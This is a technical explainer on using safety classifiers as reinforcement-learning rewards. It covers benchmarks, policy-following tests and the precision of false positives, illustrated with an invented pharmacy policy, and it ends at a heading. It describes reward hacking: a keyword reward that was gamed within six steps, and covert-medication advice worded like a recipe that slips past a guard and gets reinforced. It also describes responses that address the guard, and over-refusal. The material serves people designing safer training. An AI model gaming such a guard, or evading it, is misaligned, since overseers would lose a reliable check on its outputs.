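# Using Policy-Conditioned Safety Classifiers as Reinforcement Learning Rewards

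## What guard models are and how a reward trains a model

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that labels a language model's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. Most guards are themselves language models, fine-tuned for this task. Companies use them to filter messages to and from chat assistants, and an application can block a flagged message or pass it to a slower, stronger model for review. A guard's labels can also provide the scores for reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely.

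A written policy defines what counts as unsafe by setting out which content an assistant may and may not produce. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant for questions about medicines. Its policy lets the assistant state the dose range on a medicine's packaging, but not explain how to exceed the maximum dose or how to medicate someone covertly. A customer asks how much of a painkiller an adult can take in a day, and the assistant quotes the range from the packaging. The correct label for this response is "safe". If the assistant had also explained how to take more than the maximum, the correct label would be "unsafe". The label a guard gives a response, with or without a probability attached, is its verdict.

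A guard can make two kinds of errors. A false positive is an acceptable response that the guard flags. For example, it might flag a response that only quotes a dose range because a drug name appears next to a number. A false negative is a violating response that the guard passes, such as advice, worded like a cooking tip, on hiding a sedative in someone's dinner.

### Prompts and responses

A guard can judge what the user wrote or what the assistant wrote, and the two judgements often differ. The standard example comes from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Meta's first guard. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe, but the response falls under criminal planning. Inan and colleagues got both judgements from a single model by changing the wording of its instructions.

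The pharmacy assistant has cases like this too. A woman asks how to get her father to take his tablets, which is an acceptable question, but a response that tells her to crush them into his soup without his knowledge breaks the written policy. The reverse happens when someone asks how to drug a flatmate and the assistant declines, so the response is acceptable even though the prompt is not. Only the verdict on the response matters for training, because the prompts come from a fixed dataset and only the responses can change. The guard still needs the prompt as context.

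Judging responses may also be less contentious than judging prompts. The Qwen team at Alibaba compared guards and benchmarks in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and found more disagreement about prompts than about responses. The team suspects this is because some benchmarks label borderline prompts as safe on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others label them as unsafe.

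### Where a guard gets its rules

The oldest kind of guard has no access to the written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers label thousands of examples according to the policy, then train a classifier that has to learn from the labels what the policy allows. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, and with tens of thousands of good labels they can still outperform a guard that reasons from the policy text. But editing the policy doesn't change the classifier's behavior. If the pharmacy decides to allow a new kind of dosing advice, someone has to relabel the data and retrain the classifier.

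Other guards carry a fixed taxonomy, a list of harm categories with short descriptions, in their prompt. Llama Guard had six categories, including criminal planning and self-harm. Qwen3Guard has eight that apply to responses, and a middle verdict, "controversial", for content that different applications could reasonably treat differently. It learned them from more than 1.19 million examples. Because training always used the same list, putting different rules in the prompt may not change the verdicts much. When training Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues tried to prevent this by deleting categories at random and relabelling an example as safe when the category it violated was gone. They reported some success with new taxonomies, so guards in this group differ in how well they adapt to new rules. Qwen3Guard adapts poorly. In tests reported in *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), its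 4-billion-parameter version caught fewer than 2% of the violations on DynaBench, a benchmark of custom rules.

A policy-conditioned guard receives the written policy at run time, along with the text to classify, and its verdict should change when the policy changes. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the academic model DynaGuard, and AdaGuard, which Feng and colleagues built to check software agents. AdaGuard's training data includes pairs in which the agent's recorded actions are identical and only the rules differ, so delivering the same document is a violation in one example and permitted in the other. The pharmacy equivalent would be an answer about doses above the label maximum that is forbidden in the public assistant but allowed in a version for hospital pharmacists.

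### Sample, score, reinforce

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by repeating a short loop. The model receives a prompt and samples a response. A reward function takes the prompt and response and returns a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that responses with high rewards become more likely and those with low rewards less likely. Each response sampled and scored this way is called a rollout. One training run in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) had 300 steps, each with 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt, for a total of 76,800 rollouts. The reward usually applies to the response as a whole. If the fourth sentence of an answer about painkillers breaks the rules, the whole answer gets a lower score, and the score doesn't identify which sentence broke them.

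The word "policy" has two meanings in this subject. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever picks the actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat whose policy is the rule that switches the heater on below 70°F. For a language model, the action is the response, so the policy is the model itself. People who work on content safety use the same word for their rules. The Qwen3Guard report uses both senses, with a chapter on its "safety policy" and a later reference to a "policy model" in training. Here, "written policy" always means the rules, and "trained model" always means the language model being optimized.

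Left to itself, the loop can push the trained model a long way from where it started. Lambert lists what runs that went off the rails have produced: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters. The usual restraint is a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In practice the algorithm takes each sampled response, computes its log-probability under the trained model, and subtracts its log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The average of these differences estimates the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically. Training then maximizes

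average reward − β × KL divergence

where a large β holds the trained model close to its starting point and a small β leaves it freer to chase reward. The penalty takes no account of whether a change is good or bad. It makes every change cost something.

A score also needs a point of comparison, since a reward of 0.6 is good for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. Older algorithms trained a second network to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need that network. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. It makes responses that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. For example, if a customer asks how to secretly medicate a relative, some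 of the sampled responses might comply while others decline and suggest talking to a pharmacist. The ones that decline score above average, so they become more likely.

When every response in a group earns the same score, GRPO gets no training signal from that group, so it treats a group of only unsafe responses the same as a group of only safe ones. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful prompts with a safe-or-unsafe reward and found that half of their groups of eight contained only unsafe responses.

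### From human preferences to ready-made guards

Developers have gradually removed people from the scoring of responses, and using a classifier's verdict as the reward is the latest step. In the standard recipe of 2022, annotators compared pairs of responses, and developers trained a reward model to predict which one people would prefer. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harm. A language model chose the better of two responses according to one of roughly ten written principles, and a reward model learned from those choices and from human labels for helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) kept human labels but trained two models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm that also sorted responses into safe and unsafe. *Rule Based Rewards for Language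 Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) did not train a reward model for safety. Instead, it broke OpenAI's rules into yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology", had a language model grade each one, and added the weighted grades directly to the reward. This method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback, and needed only 518 hand-labelled responses to tune the grader.

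Current practice still builds on this earlier work. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a score for adherence to a written content policy. These projects built their graders specifically for training. The Qwen team instead trained another model using verdicts from Qwen3Guard, an existing filter. A training run in *ThinkSafe* (2026) used the probability that a guard assigns to the word "safe" as its reward, and Lee and colleagues have done the same with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns only probabilities, and with the open guard WildGuard.

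Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train guards, which is easy to confuse with using a guard as the reward. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard with a group-relative method much like GRPO, using a reward that measured how well AdaGuard's list of violated rules matched a reference answer. OpenAI trained its internal safety classifier by rewarding it for agreeing with human experts. In both cases, training changes the guard, and the score comes from labelled answers. When a finished guard serves as the reward, its weights stay frozen while training changes another model, and no reference answers exist for that model's new responses.

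### From filter to reward

Using a guard as the reward is attractive mostly for practical reasons. A team that already runs one needs no new preference labels, which are expensive and become outdated when the rules change. Preference labels also reflect the annotators' own views. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. People can inspect a written policy and argue about it, but Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. Small guards are also cheap to run. Lee and colleagues paid $0.14 to score 4,324 test items with Jev; at that rate, scoring all 76,800 rollouts of a training run would cost roughly $2.50. Guards that reason at length before each verdict cost more. OpenAI has at times used as much as 16%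 of a launch's total computing power on safety reasoning.

However, each kind of error has a larger effect when a guard model is used as a reward than when it is used as a filter. A filter mostly handles text that nobody wrote to get past it. Some users do try, but the assistant's own answers have not adapted to the filter's mistakes. A reward scores text from a model that training is pushing towards higher scores. A false positive in a filter blocks one good answer to one customer, while in a reward it trains the model away from answers of that type. The likely result is over-refusal, which means refusing requests that the written policy allows. Lambert's example is a chat model from 2023 that would not explain how to kill a Linux process, although Lambert blames the deployment settings of the time as well as the training.

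Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, go further and argue that ordinary guards "cannot serve as inner-loop rewards". A guard trained to separate safe from unsafe tends to give probabilities very near zero or one, which show little about whether a borderline answer was slightly or badly wrong. The point about borderline answers seems right, but "cannot" is too strong, because the Qwen team had already made a model much safer by using Qwen3Guard's verdicts as rewards, once they added a score for helpfulness.

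The harder problem is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a small case in which a guard had to give a label and an explanation that agreed with each other. When the reward only checked for matching keywords, it rose to nearly its maximum within the first six training steps, with no real gain in agreement. Learned rewards can fail in the same way, only more slowly. Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a set of preference data in half, built a reward model from each half, and trained a model against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that reward model's score stopped carrying over to the other's.

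Suppose the pharmacy's guard mistakenly passes advice on covert medication when it is written like a recipe. When the guard is used as a filter, it lets through the few answers that happen to take that form. In training, the first such answer to a covert-dosing prompt gets a higher reward than the plainly worded violations in its group, and if the reward also includes helpfulness, it can score higher than a refusal. The update makes recipe-like answers more likely, so the next batch contains more of them.

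## Writing the policy and choosing a guard that follows it

A developer training an assistant against a policy-conditioned guard has to write rules the guard can apply, then check that its verdicts depend on those rules. This check matters more when the guard is used as a reward than as a filter, because training can teach the assistant to follow the guard's quirks instead of the written rules.

### What goes in and what comes out

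Most policy-conditioned guards take a prompt with four parts. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists them as an instruction, the safety policies, the content to judge and an output requirement. The instruction tells the guard whether to judge the user's message or the assistant's. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) puts this choice in a separate field, the target type. When the guard provides a reward, the target is always the response. Clear markers should separate the content from the instruction, because a response can contain text that addresses the guard.

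inclusionAI's *SingGuard*, the download page for an open guard from the Chinese company Ant Group, shows a concrete format for the rules. Each rule has a lettered title, such as "B. Real-World Crimes", and a short description. A last entry, "Safe", covers content that matches no rule. When the content is a question about where to buy a gun, the example output starts with the word "unsafe", continues with the guard's reasoning and ends with the title of the crimes rule. A fast mode leaves out the reasoning.

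A reward may need only the first word of that output, but the rule title is still useful because it shows which rule the guard applied. If a guard flags a covert-medication recipe under "exceeding the maximum dose", the reward is correct, but the guard has applied the wrong rule and may well miss the next such recipe.

According to the same page, a supplied policy replaces the guard's default categories, so the guard judges only by the new rules. If the policy contained only two rules about medicines, the guard can be expected to pass instructions for building a bomb. The developer therefore has to copy general safety rules into the policy or run a second guard for them. inclusionAI also warns that the first line of the output may be unreadable, or that the title may not match any rule in the policy. If this happened for 1% of verdicts in a run of 76,800 rollouts, 768 rollouts would have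 no valid verdict. The training code needs an explicit way to handle them, or it may silently count them as safe.

### A policy for the pharmacy assistant

Here is a short policy for the pharmacy assistant, invented for illustration.

> **Definitions**
>
> The labelled maximum is the largest single or daily dose on the medicine's packaging. Covert medication means giving a medicine to someone who does not know they are taking it.
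>
> **Rule A: Exceeding the maximum dose**
>
> A response violates this rule if it gives an amount, a schedule or a method for taking more than the labelled maximum.
>
> **Rule B: Covert medication**
>
> A response violates this rule if it explains how to hide a medicine from the person taking it, even if the motive is kind.
>
> **Safe**
>
> A response is safe if it violates neither rule. Safe responses include those that quote the dose range on the packaging, warn against exceeding the maximum, describe the signs of an overdose and where to get help, explain how to mix a medicine with food for someone who knows about it, or decline to answer.
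>
> **Borderline examples**
>
> - "Take one or two tablets every six hours, and no more than eight a day." This is safe if these are the figures on the packaging.
> - "Plenty of people take a third tablet when two don't help." This violates Rule A if the maximum is two, because it suggests a larger amount without openly recommending it.
> - "Crush it into yoghurt, and tell him it's in there." This is safe.
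> - "Crush it into a strongly flavoured soup." This violates Rule B if the customer has said that her father must not find out, even though the response never mentions secrecy.

The policy lists safe responses because a guard's earlier training also affects its classifications. A guard trained on many harmful conversations about drugs needs an explicit statement that quoting a dose is acceptable. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a safe case with an unsafe case under the same rule in some of its test policies. The strictest one permits art that shows a couple in a modest embrace but forbids any image of a kiss, a boundary that few guards would apply correctly without the examples.

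Both rules depend on things a reader can find in the response, such as an amount or a method. "Do not give irresponsible dosing advice" would leave the guard to decide what is irresponsible. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) takes this idea further in a benchmark for image guards. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it contained a real weapon or had a medical context, and a fixed rule then turned the facts into a label. The models agreed unanimously on 97.5% of the facts. That figure probably overstates the method's reliability, since most of the listed facts must be absent from most images. Still, recording the facts separately would let two pharmacists who disagree about a verdict find out whether they read the response differently or the rule differently.

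People should label some responses using the policy before a guard does, because a guard cannot be reliably right about a rule that its writers interpret in different ways. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, did this while building a large set of custom policies. In each round they compared human judgements with automatic labels on 40 samples, removed ambiguous policies and improved the labelling prompt. Agreement reached 90% after four rounds. For the pharmacy, two pharmacists could independently label the same few dozen responses and rewrite any rule on which they often differ.

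### Several rules at once

A guard that handles one rule well can still do badly on a whole policy. The clearest figures are in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), which covers gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard released in two sizes of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal counterpart to it. Testers gave each model a text and several policies at once, and counted the answer as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger open guard 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking 43.2%. The two gpt-oss models that OpenAI fine-tuned to make the open guards scored about 32%, so fine-tuning on policy labelling added roughly 12 to 14 points.

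These scores look worse than they are because exact match is a harsh measure. If a guard is right about each policy with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it is right about all *k* policies with probability *p*^*k*. With ten policies and 93% accuracy on each, that is 0.93^10, or about 48%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate per-policy accuracy from the 46.3% score. If errors were independent, it would be about 93% with ten policies and 77% with three. Real errors tend to cluster on difficult texts, which makes the exact-match score higher than the formula predicts.

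A guard can name the wrong rule and still give the right reward if the reward depends only on whether a response breaks any rule. For example, a guard that cites Rule A for a response that breaks Rule B fails the exact-match test, but the reward is still correct. The pharmacy should therefore measure how often the guard reaches the right overall verdict and how often it names the right rule.

On older benchmarks with familiar categories of harm, the models differ little. The open guards reached an F1 score of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, against 82.8% for Safety Reasoner. F1 is high only when a guard catches most violations and most of its flags are correct. On ToxicChat, a set of real user queries, gpt-5-thinking and Safety Reasoner both did slightly better than the open guards. For more complex risks, OpenAI suggests training a dedicated classifier, which can still be more accurate.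 A dedicated classifier would suit a pharmacy with stable rules and years of labelled conversations better than one that is still rewriting Rule A every month.

Hoover and colleagues built their benchmark, DynaBench, for rules that standard lists of harms don't contain, such as limits on refunds. Their motivating case was Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered. Typical rules in the benchmark are "Do not give discounts" and a ban on returns for orders more than 60 days old. The team wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined and paraphrased these into 40,000 policies. Language models then wrote conversations in which an assistant followed or broke the policy.

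The labels came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hoover and colleagues had it judge each conversation against one rule at a time, because general models judge best that way, and counted a conversation as a violation if it broke any rule. Three people checked 743 of the harder training examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels. The test set has 543 conversations based on handwritten scenarios. Its median policy has ten rules, and its longest has 91.

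Guards with fixed categories did very badly on this test. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard, scored an F1 of 13.1%, even though the testers had added a custom category that counted any broken rule as unsafe. It scored 84.2% on HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests. DynaGuard, which Hoover and colleagues trained on their own data, scored 73.1% on this test when it reasoned before answering and 72.5% when it answered directly. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model given the policy in its prompt, scored 70.1%, only three points below DynaGuard's higher score.

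Training on custom rules mattered much more than reasoning. In a separate comparison, Hoover and colleagues started with a general 4-billion-parameter model that scored 26.7%. Training it on ordinary safety data raised the score to 33.3%. Training on DynaBench with labels alone raised it to 75.9%, and a longer recipe with reasoning and reinforcement learning reached 75.4%. GuardReasoner, a guard trained to explain its judgements about general harm, scored 51.1% when it answered directly but only 22.0% when it reasoned first. Its reasoning probably led it back to the general idea of harm it had learned instead of the rules in the prompt.

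Long policies are harder for guards as well. A general Qwen3 model became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. This is a reason to keep the pharmacy's policy short, or to ask the guard about each rule separately and flag the response if any answer is "unsafe". Separate questions take more compute, and each adds another chance of a false positive. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses on each of ten rules, and these errors are independent, it wrongly flags nearly 10% of acceptable responses overall.

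Published scores on these benchmarks also depend on how the testers set up the prompt. In the AdaGuard tests, Qwen3Guard's catch rate on DynaBench was so low that its F1 would be below 4%. Pham and colleagues report an F1 of 70.4% on the same benchmark for a guard of the same family and size. The two teams must have supplied the rules or converted the labels differently. Neither number shows how the guard would perform with the pharmacy's own prompt, so the pharmacy has to test the exact prompt that will produce the reward.

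### Making the verdict depend on the rules

A good score does not prove that a guard used the policy. Many rules forbid things that look bad anyway, and a guard can classify those cases correctly using a general notion of harm. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking conversations that violated a policy and removing only the rule each one broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". A general 4-billion-parameter model changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version did so in 82%. The 8-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard, despite being trained on custom policies, did so in only 36% and kept flagging the rest.

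The order of the rules also affected accuracy, although it shouldn't. When Li, Zhao and Xiao rearranged the list on another benchmark, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%, while the accuracy of the general model with reasoning barely changed. They conclude that DynaGuard's specialised training reduced some of the policy-following ability that ordinary models keep. Deleting a rule is a narrow test, however, and it favours lenient guards, because a guard that rarely flags anything will tend to pass the edited case. A fair test has to check the verdict before and after the edit.

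One remedy is to train the guard on the same content under different rules. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI security lab, describes a way to do this on a large scale. The team takes a labelled example and edits the policy by widening a rule, adding an exemption, changing what evidence or intent a rule requires, or changing which rule takes priority. They then relabel the example under the edited policy. In the pharmacy's case, the answer about crushing a tablet into soup is unsafe under Rule B, but could become safe if the rule exempted cases in which a doctor had approved covert medication.

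Some edits should not change the label, so the team collects all four kinds of example: unsafe to safe, safe to unsafe, unsafe to unsafe and safe to safe. Without the examples whose label stays the same, a guard could learn to change its verdict whenever the policy looks unfamiliar. The team also varies the rules' wording and lettering, and gives full descriptions in some prompts and only titles in others, so a guard gains little by memorizing that "Rule B" is usually the one that matters. Li, Zeng and colleagues similarly draw a new selection of rules for each training example, but always include the one that the content breaks.

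On tests where the rules changed, SingGuard's slow mode reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for a general model of the same size, but it still got more than a quarter of the verdicts wrong.

Song and colleagues address the problem more directly, although only for images. Each of their training pairs has one image and two policies, one that blocks the image and one that lets it pass. Ordinary training would treat these as two separate examples. Song and colleagues add a loss that compares them:

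loss = max(0, *m* − [*s*(block) − *s*(pass)])

Here *s*(block) and *s*(pass) are the guard's scores for "unsafe" under the blocking and passing policies, and *m* is a margin. The loss is zero only when *s*(block) exceeds *s*(pass) by at least *m*. If the guard's score depends only on the image, it is the same under both policies, so the loss is *m* however confident the guard is.

Training on the matched pairs helped only when it included the comparison loss. After ordinary training on randomized policies, the 7-billion-parameter guard had an average F1 of 72.9%. Further training on the pairs lowered F1 to 59.2% without the comparison loss and raised it to 76.9% with it. On policies absent from training, the share of pairs in which the guard judged both sides correctly rose from 57.5% to 70.4%, but on familiar policies it fell from 83.1% to 73.8%. A developer with unusual rules would probably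 accept that tradeoff.

The paired score matters because a guard can fail completely to follow the policy and still get a moderate F1. Song and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the guard blocks the image under one policy and passes it under the other, and they average the results into a Policy Shift Score. One small general model had an F1 of 65.9% on the familiar policies, but its accuracy was exactly 50% and its Policy Shift Score was 2.0%. A guard that flags nearly everything would score about the same. When half of the cases are violations, flagging every case gives an F1 of 67% and gets no pair right. GuardReasoner-VL, a specialised image guard, had a Policy Shift Score of 3.2%, which is little better, and an average F1 of 59.2%.

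Adding policy text to a guard's training data does not by itself teach it to follow policies in general. Pham and colleagues first trained a small guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, on safety cases without custom policies, rewritten as prompts, responses, conversations and records of software agents at work. They then added examples with policies from the training half of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark of rules for software agents. The guard's F1 on the test half rose from 64.78% to 70.26%. On DynaBench, which has different kinds of rules, it rose only from 74.93% to 75.32%. If the pharmacy fine-tunes a guard on its own rules, it should expect the guard to improve mainly on rules like those, and it should rerun its tests after any large rewrite of the policy.

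### What reasoning costs in training

A guard used as a filter can apply slow reasoning to only a few suspicious messages, but one used as a reward usually scores every rollout. Li, Zhao and Xiao timed several guards on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, processing one text at a time. The table below combines their timings, averaged over two benchmarks, with the 76,800 rollouts in the training run by Lee and colleagues. The accuracy figures are for a version of DynaBench with shuffled rules and added cases in which the violated rule is missing.

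| Guard | Accuracy | Time per verdict | Time for 76,800 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard, 4 billion parameters | 59.5% | 0.23 s | 5 hours |
| LPG, 4 billion | 72.2% | 0.75 s | 16 hours |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | 71.8% | 1.30 s | 28 hours |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, 4 billion | 65.0% | 8.38 s | 179 hours |

A real run would score many responses at once on several GPUs, so the totals matter less than the ratios between them. A guard that takes eleven times as long to judge each response can still easily become the slowest part of training.

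LPG keeps some of the benefit of reasoning without writing it out. It learns from a teacher model trained to work in three stages: identify the user's intent, find the rules that apply, and give a verdict with the number of any violated rule. LPG replaces the first two stages with ten latent tokens. A latent token is the model's internal state, passed back in as the next input without being turned into a word. During training, LPG learns to match the teacher's internal state at the point where the verdict begins. Without this matching, accuracy fell by nearly 20 points.

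On the altered DynaBench test, the same design with no latent tokens scored 68.1%. Adding ten latent tokens raised the score to 72.2%, and full written reasoning raised it to 73.1%, so the latent tokens provided about four of the five points gained from written reasoning. LPG's advantage over other guards is less certain. It beat DynaGuard's larger version by less than half a point on this test and by 15 points on a benchmark whose training data was used to train LPG. Neither guard was trained on PolicyGuardBench, where LPG scored 77.9% and DynaGuard's smaller version scored 77.0%.

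Another way to save time is to reason only about difficult cases. SingGuard's hybrid mode gives a one-word verdict and stops if the guard is confident enough. Otherwise it goes through the rules one by one. OpenAI does something similar in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers select the content that Safety Reasoner then reviews. The weakness of this approach in training is that confident mistakes never reach the slower check.

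Whether reasoning is worth the extra time depends on how the guard was trained. Reasoning helped the general models in the tests by Li, Zhao and Xiao, and raised the Policy Shift Score of a large general model from 18.6% to 29.8%. But it made almost no difference to DynaGuard, and Song and colleagues' larger guard had an F1 12 points lower when trained to reason than when trained to answer directly. Reasoning therefore seems worthwhile for a general model with a policy in its prompt, but answering directly, which is faster, is a sensible starting point for a guard trained to give short verdicts on custom rules.

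Developers can inspect a guard's written reasoning, but it can mislead them. OpenAI warns that its guards' reasoning can include invented content that doesn't match the policy they were given. The SingGuard team found that once a guard has written "safe" or "unsafe", the reasoning that follows may only justify that word. The team therefore excluded the first word from the reinforcement learning update, so that the reward would apply to the reasoning and the final answer. Reasoning that cites Rule B correctly is weak evidence that Rule B caused the verdict. Changing Rule B and checking the verdict again is a much better test.

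### The policy-swap test

The pharmacy can run such a test in a day or two, using a second policy that reverses some of the rules and keeps the rest. Suppose the second policy is for hospital pharmacists. It allows advice on doses above the labelled maximum, but it forbids quoting the dose range on the packaging, because staff must use the hospital's own tables. Covert medication remains forbidden. The ban on quoting the packaging is deliberately odd. Piao and colleagues also used odd policies, because a guard can't get them right from common sense.

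The responses should come from the model that the pharmacy is about to train, with enough examples of each kind:

| Response | Public policy | Hospital policy |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to exceed the maximum | Unsafe | Safe |
| Quotes the dose range on the packaging | Safe | Unsafe |
| Explains how to medicate someone covertly | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Declines to answer | Safe | Safe |

Two pharmacists label every response under both policies and discard any on which they disagree. The guard then judges each response once under each policy, with the prompt and settings otherwise the same as in training. In the first two rows, a response counts as a success if both verdicts are right. A guard that flags everything gets half of those verdicts right but has no successes. A guard that is right 90% of the time under each policy, with independent errors, succeeds on 81% of responses. The last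 two rows show whether the guard also changes verdicts that should stay the same.

With 200 responses that should change and a success rate near 70%, the margin of error is about six points. That is enough to distinguish a guard that follows the policy from one that mostly ignores it, but not to choose between two similar guards. The pharmacy can repeat the test with the rules in a different order and with neutral titles such as "Rule 1". If the verdicts change, the guard relies more on layout or titles than on the definitions.

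There is no published pass mark for a guard used as a reward, so the kinds of errors it makes are more informative than the number. If the guard still flags high-dose advice under the hospital policy, it is applying a general idea of drug safety, and a hospital assistant trained on its scores would learn to withhold answers that the policy allows. If it still passes label doses under the same policy, it is missing a ban that appears only in the written text, and training would reward the assistant for breaking that ban.

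## Measuring the guard's errors before training

A guard that follows the written policy can still make too many mistakes to serve as a reward. Before training, the pharmacy needs to know how often its guard is wrong, whether it mostly flags good answers or passes bad ones, and how far to trust the probability it gives with each verdict. To find out, the pharmacy needs to have people label a sample of responses and compare their labels with the guard's.

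### Labelling the model's own responses

The sample should come from the model that the pharmacy is about to train, because a guard's accuracy varies with the model that wrote the text. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested guards on ten chat models' answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 91.2% on answers from Starling and 60.0% on answers from Llama 2. Each model supplied only 33 to 69 answers, so some of that gap is probably due to chance. But with a range this wide, the pharmacy can't infer the guard's accuracy on its own model from a published average.

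If 2% of the model's answers break the policy, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 violations, which is too few to measure the guard's miss rate. The pharmacy can collect more by sampling heavily from prompts that invite violations, such as questions about hiding tablets in food. It shouldn't collect them from answers the guard flagged, because the guard has caught all of those and its miss rate would look like zero. The pharmacists who label the answers shouldn't see the guard's verdicts. The pharmacy can use a separate random sample to estimate how common violations are in normal output.

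### The table of verdicts

Suppose the pharmacists label 1,000 responses and find 200 that violate the policy and 800 that are acceptable. These numbers, like all the pharmacy's figures here, are invented. The guard's verdicts on the same responses are:

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The guard catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable responses. Of its 220 flags, 180 are correct, a precision of 82%. The guard therefore looks accurate enough to use as a reward.

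But violations made up 20% of the audit only because the pharmacists searched for them. In 10,000 training rollouts with 2% violations, 200 responses violate the policy and 9,800 are acceptable. The guard still catches 90% of the violations (180) and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable responses (490). Only 180 of its 670 flags are right, so precision falls to 27%. Most of the penalties then fall on acceptable responses, even though the guard's error rates are the same as in the audit.

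The general formula is

precision = *v* × *r* / (*v* × *r* + (1 − *v*) × *f*)

where *v* is the share of responses that violate the policy, *r* is the share of violations that the guard catches, and *f* is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. When *v* is small, *f* matters most. To get back to 82% precision in the 10,000 rollouts, the guard could wrongly flag only 40 of the 9,800 acceptable responses, or about 0.4%. F1 depends on the mix too, because it includes precision. The same guard has an F1 of 86% in the audit and 41% in the rollouts.

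*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives a measured example from an unrelated field, in which one detector was applied to three pools of data tied to US economic announcements. Its precision was 91% in a pool where 82% of the cases were positive, and 18.3% in a pool where 10.5% were, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted. Someone who validated the detector on the first of these pools and expected similar precision on the second would have overestimated it by a factor of about five.

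Precision also falls as training makes violations rarer. In one run by Lee and colleagues, the share of harmful answers to harmful prompts fell from about 10% early in training to 3% later. If the pharmacy's violation rate fell by the same amount and its guard's error rates stayed constant, the guard's precision would fall from 67% to 36%. The pharmacy should therefore calculate precision for both its starting violation rate and the rate it hopes to reach.

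The audit's sampling error also makes the precision estimate uncertain. With 40 false positives among 800 responses, the 5% false positive rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. If 2% of responses are violations, that error alone means precision could be anywhere from 22% to 34%.

### Comparing guards by the direction of their errors

Two guards with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards and six general-purpose models on the same public benchmark items, about half of them harmful. The table below shows the results on six of the benchmarks. The last column applies the formula above to the measured error rates, assuming that 2% of responses are violations.

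| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Precision at 2% violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 21% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 12% |
| Aegis guard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 8% |
| Average of the general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 5% |

WildGuard misses far less harm than Llama Guard 3, but a larger share of its flags would be wrong. The pharmacy shouldn't expect these exact rates, because the benchmarks contain many deliberately difficult items, and WildGuard and the Aegis guard were trained on data related to some of them. But it still has to choose which of the two kinds of error it would rather have more of.

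The direction of the errors can depend on details of the prompt unrelated to safety. Hu asked the general-purpose models to answer (A) for "flag" or (B) for "do not flag", then swapped the letters. On a benchmark of everyday moral judgements, one of them, OLMo, went from missing 80% of the immoral actions to wrongly flagging 73% of the acceptable ones. The pharmacy's audit therefore has to use exactly the same prompt as the reward, including the order of the labels.

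### Splitting the table by rule and by difficulty

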